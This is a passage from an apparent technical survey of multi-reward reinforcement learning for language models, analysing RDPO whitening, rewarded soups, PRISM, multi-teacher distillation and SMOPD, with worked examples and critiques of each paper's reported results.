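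Bai and colleagues report that quantile normalisation spread the advantage more evenly over the rollouts in all four tasks, as it was designed to do. This doesn't establish that the more even distribution is better for training, because a lone failure may be the most informative response in its group.

### Whitening with a running covariance

After this step, each rollout has a vector A with one advantage for each of its rewards. RDPO estimates the covariance matrix Σ of these advantages, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. It updates the estimate at every training step:

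$$\hat\Sigma_t=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma_{t-1}+\alpha\,\hat\Sigma_{\text{batch}}$$

If α is 0.1, the current estimate of a covariance is 0.5 and a new batch gives 0.8, the estimate moves to 0.53. The method waits five steps for the estimate to settle, then computes

$$W=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}A$$

and adds up the entries of W. This operation is called whitening. If the estimate is accurate, the entries of W are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Like GDPO, RDPO finally standardises the sums across the batch.

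Each task uses only the part of the matrix that covers its own rewards. But the matrix, as described, has a single entry for the variance of the length reward, which three tasks share. If the length reward varies more in writing than in maths, that entry is wrong for both tasks, and whitening will be inexact.

### With two rewards, whitening keeps the ranking

Three of the four tasks have only two rewards. For those tasks, if both advantages have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, whitening has a much simpler effect than the matrix formula suggests. The result is not in Bai and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their formula. The covariance matrix is

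$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying it by the vector (1, 1) gives (1 + ρ) times the same vector. Multiplying Σ^(−1/2) by (1, 1) therefore gives that vector divided by √(1 + ρ). Adding up the entries of W means taking its product with (1, 1), so

$$W_1+W_2=\frac{A_1+A_2}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

This is the plain sum divided by a number that is the same for every rollout in the task. The table shows four invented rollouts with ρ = 0.5.

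| A₁ | A₂ | W₁ | W₂ | Plain sum | Whitened sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.86 | −1.26 | −0.5 | −0.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.82 | −0.82 | −2 | −1.63 |

Whitening changes the separate scores a lot, but every whitened sum is 0.82 times the plain one, so the ranking of the rollouts and their relative distances stay the same. Olaleye and colleagues prove a formula for two rewards with any weights, and it gives the same result when the weights are equal.

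Whitening can't prevent opposing rewards from cancelling either, although Bai and colleagues give preventing cancellation as one reason to use it. The second rollout's sum is 0 both before and after whitening. *GD²PO* addresses cancellation by dropping rollouts whose rewards conflict too strongly. Its strict version requires all of a rollout's advantages to have the same sign, and another sets a threshold on the signal-to-noise ratio.

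Whitening does change the weight of one task relative to the others. If ρ is 0.5 in one task and −0.5 in another, whitening multiplies the first task's sum by 0.82 and the second's by 1.41. This makes the variance of the summed advantage the same in every two-reward task. Dividing each task's plain sum by its own standard deviation would also do that. If every task had two rewards with the same correlation, the final standardisation across the batch would cancel the factor.

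The gate on length therefore conflicts with whitening. In the earlier example, the gate makes the maths rewards correlate at 0.82, so whitening multiplies the maths advantages by about 0.74. A developer who added the gate to protect correctness would end up giving maths less influence on training.

*CorrGRPO* divides the group's centred total reward by the square root of the sum of all the correlations, which is √(2 + 2ρ) for two rewards. This changes only the size of each group's update, not its direction, but it can still affect the result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with seven rewards for code solved 24.1% of the problems in a test set, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. However, CorrGRPO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the total reward, so the gain may have little to do with correlation.

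### Unequal variances and a third reward

Whitening can change the ranking when two rewards have different variances, because it gives more weight to the one that varies less. Quantile normalisation can produce such differences. In groups of 16 where half the rollouts pass, with end positions of 1/32 and 31/32, a pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of 1.86, while a graded reward with evenly spaced scores has a standard deviation of 0.96. If their correlation is 0.5, whitening gives each point of the graded reward 2.6 times the weight of a point of the pass-or-fail reward.

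This could matter in instruction following, where the program's check is usually pass-or-fail and the rubric gives a graded score. A response that passes the check but ranks second to last on the rubric has a plain sum of 1.86 − 1.32 = 0.54. One that fails the check but ranks first on the rubric has a sum of 0. With the new weights, the response that fails the check ranks well above the one that passes.

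Adding a third reward also changes the result, even if all the variances are equal. Suppose that, for writing tasks, the rubric and reward model scores have a correlation of 0.8 and the length reward is uncorrelated with either. Whitening gives the first two a weight of 0.75 each and length a weight of 1. A long response with advantages of 0.6, 0.6 and −1 then has a plain sum of 0.2 but a whitened sum of −0.11, so training discourages a response that the plain sum would have encouraged. In extreme cases, a weight can be negative. If one reward has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, and those two have a correlation of only 0.3 with each other, the first gets a weight of −0.70.

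Olaleye and colleagues show that unequal weights can also reverse a reward. If the developer gives two rewards weights of a and b, with a the larger, whitening makes the smaller one negative when

$$\rho>\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

They observed this in an experiment on school-level maths problems. Correctness had a weight of 1, and a specified answer format had a weight of 0.3 but counted only when the answer was right. The correlation started at about 0.98, above the threshold of 0.55, and correct answers in the wrong format received the largest advantages. During training, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy rose from 67.5% to 80.6%. Under GDPO, both rewards reached 0.86.

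RDPO gives its rewards equal weights, so this reversal can occur in its two-reward tasks only if the variances differ. But the experiment shows that whitening can train the policy against one of two rewards even when both are accurate and closely related.

Whether whitening is appropriate depends on what the developer means by the weights. Removing the overlap makes sense if two rewards happen to measure the same quality. But Olaleye and colleagues point out that no correction for correlation is needed if the developer wants a quality to count twice, or wants to maximise the weighted total of the original rewards. On tool calling with three rewards, their method got a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven runs (1.130 against 1.089 on average), but lower accuracy on new prompts (43.8% against 44.6%). Their method also normalises over the whole batch instead of within groups, so these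 figures don't isolate the effect of whitening.

### The efficiency measure

Bai and colleagues support RDPO with a measure they call effective information efficiency. It multiplies two numbers, each at most 1:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\underbrace{\frac{(\sum_k w_k)^2}{n\sum_k w_k^2}}_{\text{balance}}\times\underbrace{\frac{n}{\sum_{j,k}|\rho_{jk}|}}_{\text{lack of overlap}}$$

Here n is the number of rewards, w_k is the effective weight of reward k after standardisation, and ρ_jk is the correlation between rewards j and k. For two rewards, the second factor is 1/(1 + |ρ|). With GRPO's hidden weights of 2 and 0.5 from the previous section, the first factor is 0.74. With a correlation of 0.5, the second is 0.67, so the efficiency is 0.49. GDPO raises the first factor to 1, and perfect whitening would also raise the second to 1.

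RDPO's efficiency stayed above GDPO's throughout training. This was almost guaranteed, since the measure penalises correlation and whitening removes it. In the two-reward example above, the efficiency is 0.67 for the plain sum and 1 for the whitened sum, although both sums rank and space the rollouts identically.

The measure also doesn't reflect the quality of the rewards. Two unrelated streams of random numbers would score a perfect 1, higher than two accurate but closely correlated measures of correctness, which would score little more than 0.5. Equal weighting counts as ideal even if the developer cares far more about correctness than length.

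### Results on a small model

Bai and colleagues first tried RDPO on the previous section's small Meituan model, which belongs to the same family as LongCat-Flash. They also added each of RDPO's two steps to GDPO separately. ArenaHard's "hard" column covers difficult general requests, and MBPP+ is a programming test.

| Training | IFEval | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard, hard | ArenaHard, creative | FullStackBench | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
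|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 59.6 | 12.9 | 30.1 | 55.6 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 60.2 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 55.9 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| GDPO | 78.6 | 58.5 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 55.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Quantile step only | 81.7 | 59.7 | 12.3 | 27.5 | 56.2 | 85.4 | 77.8 |
| Whitening only | 81.3 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 56.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| RDPO | 83.55 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 21.5 | 56.9 | 85.4 | 78.5 |

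The clearest gain is on IFEval, where RDPO scored five points higher than GDPO. The programming and reasoning gains are all under two points, and the gain on HumanEval+ amounts to three of its 164 problems. Bai and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Creative writing scores fell under every method, and RDPO's was the lowest, at 21.5 compared with 30.1 before training. Bai and colleagues list the six tests on which RDPO beat GDPO but don't discuss this decline. The decline is hard to attribute to either step of RDPO, since each one alone gave a higher creative writing score than GDPO. The rewards may have caused it, because even GRPO lost four points with them.

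Whitening alone raised IFEval by 2.8 points. Even if it only rescales the instruction-following task, it could have done this by changing the balance between tasks. Under GDPO, the correlations between rewards were most noticeable in maths, code and writing. If they were mostly positive, as the gates would make them, whitening reduced the influence of those three tasks relative to instruction following. For example, with correlations of 0.5 in maths and 0.1 in instruction following, the influence of instruction following would grow by about 17% relative to maths. Running GDPO with the tasks reweighted to match these changes in influence would show whether whitening helps in any other way.

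### Results on LongCat-Flash

The large run compares the starting model, GRPO and RDPO on 14 tests, most of which are in the table. GuideBench tests whether a model follows guidelines for a particular field, and SOP-Maze uses complicated business procedures.

| Test | Before this training | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 86.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| GuideBench | 87.8 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| SOP-Maze | 37.8 | 34.8 | 38.2 |
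| WritingBench | 83.2 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, creative | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| ArenaHard, hard | 49.4 | 65.8 | 76.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| GPQA, science | 66.4 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| FullStackBench | 65.1 | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.1 | 60.9 | 63.8 |

RDPO did better than GRPO on 12 of the 14 tests. GRPO made the model worse on eight tests, and RDPO on three. On the eight maths, science and programming tests, RDPO finished within 1.5 points of the starting model, so its main benefit there was avoiding most of GRPO's losses. The large improvements were in writing and general requests.

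Those improvements deserve some caution because language models judge the responses on WritingBench and ArenaHard. The policy was trained on scores from a judge and a reward model, so it may have learned to produce responses that such models rate higher than people would. Human comparisons, or at least figures for response length, would help show whether this happened.

The large run also lacks a GDPO baseline, which matters more than any single score. GDPO already normalises each reward separately, which GRPO does not, and RDPO adds quantiles and whitening. Separate normalisation could plausibly account for much of the gain in writing. Bai and colleagues compress the reward model's widely spread raw scores into the range from 0 to 1, which may leave most of them close together. GRPO's hidden weights would then give the preference reward little influence, and GDPO would correct that without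 quantiles or whitening.

Results from the small model can't fill this gap, because RDPO had the lowest creative-writing score of all the methods on the small model and the highest on LongCat-Flash. Bai and colleagues don't explain the difference. They describe the large run as consistent with the small one, including on open-ended tasks, which is true of IFEval and of ArenaHard's hard requests, where RDPO did best in both runs.

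## One policy per reward, combined afterwards: PRISM and distillation from specialists

RDPO, GDPO and plain weighted sums all reduce several rewards to one advantage per rollout and use it to update one policy. A developer can instead train a policy for each reward and combine the policies afterwards. Each policy then learns from a clearer signal, but the developer has to combine them without losing what each has learned.

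### Averaging the weights: rewarded soups

An early method averages the models' parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, started from one fine-tuned model, trained a copy on each reward and combined the copies:

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

Here θᵢ stands for the parameters of the model trained on reward i. A developer who wants more of that reward can raise λᵢ without further training, whereas training on a weighted sum of rewards requires a new run for every new trade-off.

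Averaging two good networks doesn't necessarily produce a good one, so the method relies on the hypothesis that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the separate models do on average. For example, if a model has one parameter θ and the rewards are −θ² and −(θ − 1)², the specialists are at 0 and 1. Each scores 0 on its own reward and −1 on the other, so their average on each reward is −0.5. The model halfway between them scores −0.25 on both. The hypothesis would fail if a reward dipped between the specialists. Rame and colleagues prove that it holds approximately for rewards shaped much like these, but that shape is a reasonable description only while the models stay close to their common starting point.

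They tested the method on LLaMA-7B with pairs of reward models. For news summaries, one reward model measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. The averaged models gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as a series of weighted-sum runs, so the method saved training but did not improve the result. Their distance from the ideal, where lower is better, was 0.367 on news against 0.340 for the weighted sums, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. For most of the other text tasks, both reward models measured whether an answer was adequate, so little in their training would make the specialists diverge. *Conditional Language Policy* later proved that combining finished specialists can be nearly optimal when the best policies for the separate rewards are aligned, and that it fails otherwise.

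### From a sum of rewards to a product of policies

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum suggests combining the policies' probabilities instead of their parameters. Trained on reward r_k alone, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r_k/β). Raise each of these policies to a power α_k and multiply them together. If the powers add up to 1,

$$\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\alpha_k}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k\alpha_k r_k(x,y)\right)$$

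The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. A developer who has the single-reward policies can therefore compute the best policy for any weights without training on the sum. If two rewards each have a weight of 1, the exponents add up to 2, so the product must be divided by π_ref once.

This holds in the four-response example from the opening section. The helpful but unsafe response had a probability of 60% in the reference policy and 90.5% after training on helpfulness alone. Training on safety alone would lower it to 25.6%. Multiplying 0.905 by 0.256 and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.386. Rescaling the results for all four responses to add up to 1 turns this into 66.7%, the same probability as after training on both rewards.

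The product therefore has all the faults of the weighted sum, including making an unsafe response more likely than it was before training. Combining policies can do better than training on the sum only if the separate policies are easier to learn, or if training on the sum stops far short of the optimum in practice.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, which a program can compute from the models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. But the formula applies to whole responses, and applying it token by token gives a different policy. Suppose two policies each choose between the first tokens X and Y with equal probability. After X they agree on everything. After Y, one policy gives the next two options 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. With powers of one half, the products add up to 1 after X but 0.6 after Y, so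 the exact formula gives X a probability of 1/1.6, or 62.5%. The token-by-token version gives it 50%, because it rescales at each token and can't account for later disagreement.

### How PRISM combines its policies

PRISM, the method in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, works token by token. It trains a positive policy for each reward and one negative policy for responses that fail on any of them. To generate a token, it adds the positive policies' logits z_k and subtracts the negative policy's logits z₋:

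$$z=\sum_k\alpha_k z_k-\gamma z_-$$

The policies share one language model, and each has its own prefix, a learned input placed before the prompt. During training, the combined policy generates the rollouts, and each positive policy learns from the advantage for its own reward.

The following example has invented logits and only two possible next tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry".

| Policy | Weight | Logit for "Sure" | Logit for "Sorry" | Probability of "Sure" |
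|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 88% |
| Safety | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Negative | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 82% |
| Combined | | 0.9 | 0.6 | 57% |

Changing the first two weights to 0.4 and 0.8 lowers the combined probability of "Sure" to 43%, with no retraining. In one experiment on tool calling, the researchers gave one positive policy a weight of 0.55, the other two 0.25 each and the negative policy 0.05. They favoured correctness, format and length in turn, and the corresponding measure rose each time. When a user asked for two cinema tickets, the version favouring correctness called the purchase tool, while the other two looked up showing times first.

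The separation is less complete than the theory assumes. The researchers also trained a small set of extra weights for the model. If all the prefixes use those weights, as the design implies, updates for different rewards still change the same parameters and can interfere.

### PRISM's gains, row by row

The table compares PRISM with the best baseline on each measure. The baselines include GDPO and GRPO on summed or multiplied rewards.

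| Test | Best baseline | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.3 | 71.3 |
| Science questions, Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Tool calling, correct format | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Tool calling, strict accuracy | 36.4 | 36.2 |
| Tool calling, accuracy ignoring the format | 52.1 | 53.5 |
| Helpfulness and safety, Alpaca | 3.26 | 3.41 |
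| Helpfulness and safety, HH-RLHF | 3.53 | 3.65 |
| Helpfulness and safety, PKU-SafeRLHF | 5.57 | 5.61 |

The gain of 17.8 points in the first row comes mostly from format. The science score averages correct format, accuracy and the share of responses that have both, over two sets of questions. On the harder set, GPQA, PRISM had 81% correct format against 26%, but its accuracy was 33% against 28%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. This model also tends to reason at length, and the researchers limited responses to 1,000 tokens in training, so some of the baselines' format failures may be responses that were cut off before the answer.

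The 8.0-point gain in the second row seems to result from an arithmetic mistake in PRISM's GPQA average, which is given as 58.45. Averaging that row's three scores the same way as in the other rows gives about 47.6, which lowers the overall score to about 65.9 and the gain to 2.6 points.

On tool calling, PRISM was slightly ahead of GDPO on two measures and level with it on the third. Replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered strict accuracy by 1.8 points and the more lenient accuracy by 0.9. Removing the negative policy lowered them by 1.5 and 0.6 points. Both the separate positive policies and the negative policy seem to help a little, although the differences are small enough that repeated runs could change the result.

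The helpfulness and safety scores come from the same reward models used to train the policies, so they show that PRISM raised its training rewards more than the baselines did, but people might not prefer its responses. The baselines nearly tied on these prompts, possibly because none of them had moved far from the starting model at the low learning rate used for this task. Comparing their scores with the starting model's would show whether this explanation is right.

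PRISM's extra computation comes when people use the model. With three rewards, it runs four branches for every token. In the researchers' test on eight GPUs, a response took 2.12 seconds instead of 2.01, because the GPUs could process the branches together. But the number of calculations grows with each reward, as the researchers acknowledge. On a server already at capacity, the extra branches would use computing power needed for other users' requests.

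### Specialists for different kinds of task

On-policy distillation avoids this running cost by training one student model to imitate several teachers. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that the Chinese company Xiaomi uses. A model fine-tuned on a broad set of examples serves as the starting point for the student and for every teacher. Each teacher then has its own reinforcement learning on one domain, such as maths or software engineering. Finally the student writes responses to prompts from all the domains, and the teacher for that domain scores every token y_t:

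$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. Unlike in GRPO, every token has its own advantage. Because the student writes the responses, training corrects the student's own mistakes, which copying the teacher's finished answers would not do.

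Ma, Wei and colleagues compared ways of combining three specialists trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column shows the average score over the domains, scaled so that in each domain the starting model scores 0 and the specialist scores 1.

| Method | Maths | Instruction following | Software engineering | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 0 |
| Specialist for each domain | 59.2% | 87.0% | 51.2% | 1 |
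| Averaging the specialists' weights | 53.7% | 71.3% | 39.6% | 0.33 |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes | 56.7% | 87.0% | 48.8% | 0.86 |
| Reinforcement learning in sequence | 55.2% | 86.5% | 47.8% | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 58.2% | 84.8% | 48.8% | 0.88 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 58.4% | 85.9% | 50.4% | 0.94 |

Plain averaging, the method of rewarded soups, recovered a third of the specialists' gains. We would expect roughly this even if the specialists didn't conflict, because the average of three models contains only a third of each one's weight change. Adding the weight changes with chosen coefficients did much better.

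Distillation had the best normalised score, 0.94 against 0.88 for joint training, but its lead in raw accuracy was small. It was ahead by 0.2 points on maths, 1.1 on instruction following and 1.6 on software engineering, or eight of the 500 test problems. The student also needed far fewer samples, about 25,000 to 30,000 in two of the domains against 150,000 or more for joint training, but the student's count excludes the samples used to train the teachers.

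Laboratories may care more that separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, each with its own settings, and that a failed run in one domain doesn't spoil the others. Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, and the student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven tests. *MOPD-Router* (2026) also lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models trained with multi-teacher distillation.

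Smaller projects have also adopted distillation from specialists. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes four teachers, for code, maths, knowledge and instruction following. Its developers wanted to avoid competing updates in joint training and a final policy that depends on the order in which the domains are trained. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) also uses teachers from four domains. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven, and its developers switched off the verifiers during distillation, so that the student learned only from the teachers' probabilities.

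Most of these specialists cover different kinds of prompt, like the separate prompt sets in DeepSeek-R1's last stage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to separating rewards, with one teacher for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. But it also uses only one teacher for each response, chosen by the type of task, so the model learns from just one of the two even when a coding answer should be both correct and harmless.

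Sending every prompt to the right teacher is not enough to balance the skills either. *Open-MOPD* (2026) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model and known domain labels, and the student still fell short of its teachers by very different amounts. The paper attributes this to the different number of tokens from each domain. If maths responses average 4,000 tokens and chat responses 400, equal numbers of prompts give maths 91% of the tokens, and so most of the update. Beam's training allows this imbalance because it averages over all tokens in a batch. The formula in *MOPD* first averages within each response, so long and short responses count equally.

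### Skills lost as rewards are added: evidence from image models

The clearest step-by-step measurement of interference comes from an image model, and language models may behave differently. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-OPD*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one reward, then on two, three and four. GenEval tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, and the text score tests whether words in the image are legible.

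| Rewards used in training | GenEval | Text score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| GenEval and text | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| The same and human preference | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| The same and image quality | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Each added reward lowered the scores for the earlier ones, but those scores stayed above the untrained model's. Fang and colleagues attribute this decline to conflicting gradients. If the runs weren't lengthened as rewards were added, part of the decline could also come from each task getting a smaller share of the training. Distilling separately trained teachers into one model gave scores of 0.92 on GenEval and 0.94 on text.

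### Several rewards on the same prompt: SMOPD

Choosing a teacher by domain doesn't help when several rewards apply to the same response. *SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case, starting from a weakness of GDPO. GDPO rescales a reward's differences within a group but can't create differences that aren't there. If almost every response in almost every group has the wrong format, the format reward is usually 0 for the whole group, and the accuracy reward determines nearly every update.

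SMOPD trains two teachers with GDPO, one with weights of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on format and the other with the weights reversed. The student then writes its own responses, and at each token its target is the average of the teachers' probabilities:

$$p_{\text{target}}(v)=\tfrac12\,p_1(v)+\tfrac12\,p_2(v)$$

A second part of the loss, called the anchor, is ordinary GDPO with equal weights on the rewards.

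Averaging the teachers' probabilities gives different results from PRISM's product. Suppose a helpfulness teacher gives "Sure" 90% and a safety teacher gives it 1%. The average is 45.5%, so the safety teacher's low probability has limited effect. PRISM's product with equal powers gives 23%. The derivation above supports the product as the way to optimise a sum of rewards, but the average has no such basis. Averaging makes sense when the teachers specialise in different tokens, for example one in the format tags and the other in the tool's inputs.

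The results on tool calling are below. The total is an accuracy reward between −3 and 3 plus a format reward of 0 or 1.

| Model | Training | Accuracy reward | Correct format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 1.737 | 5.0% | 1.787 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO, equal weights | 1.761 | 8.8% | 1.849 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy teacher | 1.779 | 1.2% | 1.791 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Format teacher | 1.771 | 97.5% | 2.746 |
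| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SMOPD | 1.765 | 97.5% | 2.740 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 1.783 | 97.5% | 2.758 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO, equal weights | 1.753 | 97.5% | 2.728 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SMOPD | 1.763 | 97.5% | 2.738 |

Wang and colleagues highlight a gain of 48% over GDPO on the smaller model. But the format teacher, which is GDPO with different weights, scored as well as SMOPD, so this gain didn't require a second teacher or distillation. On the larger model, GRPO had the highest total. The test has only 80 prompts, so 8.8% is seven responses.

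GDPO's failure on the smaller model is also unusual. Liu and colleagues trained a model of the same size on the same kind of task and averaged 80.7% correct format over five GDPO runs. A policy that rarely gets the format right may need a few lucky groups before the reward starts to vary, and a single run might not get them. Repeating SMOPD's baseline several times would show how often the failure occurs.

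API-Bank, a separate tool-calling test, provides better evidence for the merged student. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 87.1%, against 83.6% for GDPO and 80.2% for the format teacher. On another test, BFCL, it scored 70.7%, below GDPO's 72.6%.

The helpfulness teacher had a weight of 0.7 and the safety teacher had a weight of 0.3. The next table gives the average of both scores over three sets of prompts.

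| Model | GDPO | GD²PO | Better teacher | SMOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.598 | 5.650 | 5.620 | 5.669 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.498 | 5.571 | 5.522 | 5.646 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.583 | 5.605 | 5.308 | 5.590 |

SMOPD beat GDPO on all three models but lost to GD²PO on Llama. As with PRISM, the scores came from the same reward models used in training. SMOPD trains three policies while GDPO trains one, so a longer GDPO run would be a fairer baseline.

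An ablation on the 7-billion-parameter model tests the two parts of the student's loss. The anchor alone, which is GDPO, scored 5.498, distillation alone scored 5.544, and the two together scored 5.639. Distillation alone can take the student only as far as the teachers' average, where its gradient vanishes, but the reward can push the student further. This is a reason to keep the rewards in the final stage, where *Motif 3* omits them.

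### When the reward and the teacher disagree

Combining a reward with distillation brings back the problem of mixing two signals. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, studied it on small models and school-level problems. Their teacher was the student's own starting model with the correct answer added to its prompt. The training loss was

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_R+\alpha L_D$$

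where L_R is the GRPO loss and L_D measures the distance from the teacher.

GRPO raises the probability of every token in a correct response, while the teacher may assign a low probability to some of those tokens. Jiang and colleagues compared GRPO's update with the teacher's token by token and found that they pointed in opposite directions at about 40% of positions.

The sizes of the updates also differ. Let κ be the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the distillation gradient, and φ the angle between them. For a small step, the distillation loss rises when

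$$\cos\varphi<-\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,\kappa}$$

In the experiments, the average κ ranged from about 1,400 to 12,700. With α = 0.5 and κ = 5,000, the student can move away from its teacher when the cosine between the two gradients is below −0.0002, which includes gradients that are almost perpendicular. Weighting the losses to equalise the gradients' lengths would need α = 5,000/5,001, which would leave the reward with almost no weight.

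Their method, M3, rescales both signals at each token before combining them. One version, M3-Select, ignores the teacher wherever the two signals conflict, and another, M3-Soft, gradually reduces the teacher's weight. The table gives the average training reward over the last 50 of 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
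| GRPO alone | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Fixed mixture | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Gradient lengths equalised | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.328 |
| M3-Select | 0.809 | 0.644 | 0.497 |
| M3-Soft | 0.866 | 0.673 | 0.485 |

GRPO alone also collapsed on every model, even without a teacher signal to conflict with its reward. This weakens Jiang and colleagues' explanation that the collapse resulted from mixing the signals. M3's rescaling also controls the size of each update, which might be enough to keep training stable. Running GRPO with the same rescaling and no teacher would test this.

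A more direct test of token-level conflict gave an odd result. The researchers took 30 correct responses, marked the conflicting tokens in advance and applied one update of each kind. The mixed update lowered those tokens' average log-probability by 0.00024, although the reward update alone raised it by 0.00073 and the teacher's update alone raised it by 0.00003. If two updates each raise a quantity, a mixture of them must also raise it when the steps are small enough. Opposing directions alone therefore don't explain the drop, which must come from step size, the optimiser or noise.

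The study also proposes that a fixed mixture tends to collapse when κ exceeds about 5,000. On Qwen3-1.7B, κ passed that level near step 200 and training collapsed at step 221. The rise in κ could be an early symptom of the collapse instead of its cause. It could still serve as a warning, but a developer would have to find the right level for each setup. SMOPD added its two losses with equal weight and still did better than with either loss alone, but its teachers had trained on the same rewards as its anchor, so the two signals were less likely to conflict.
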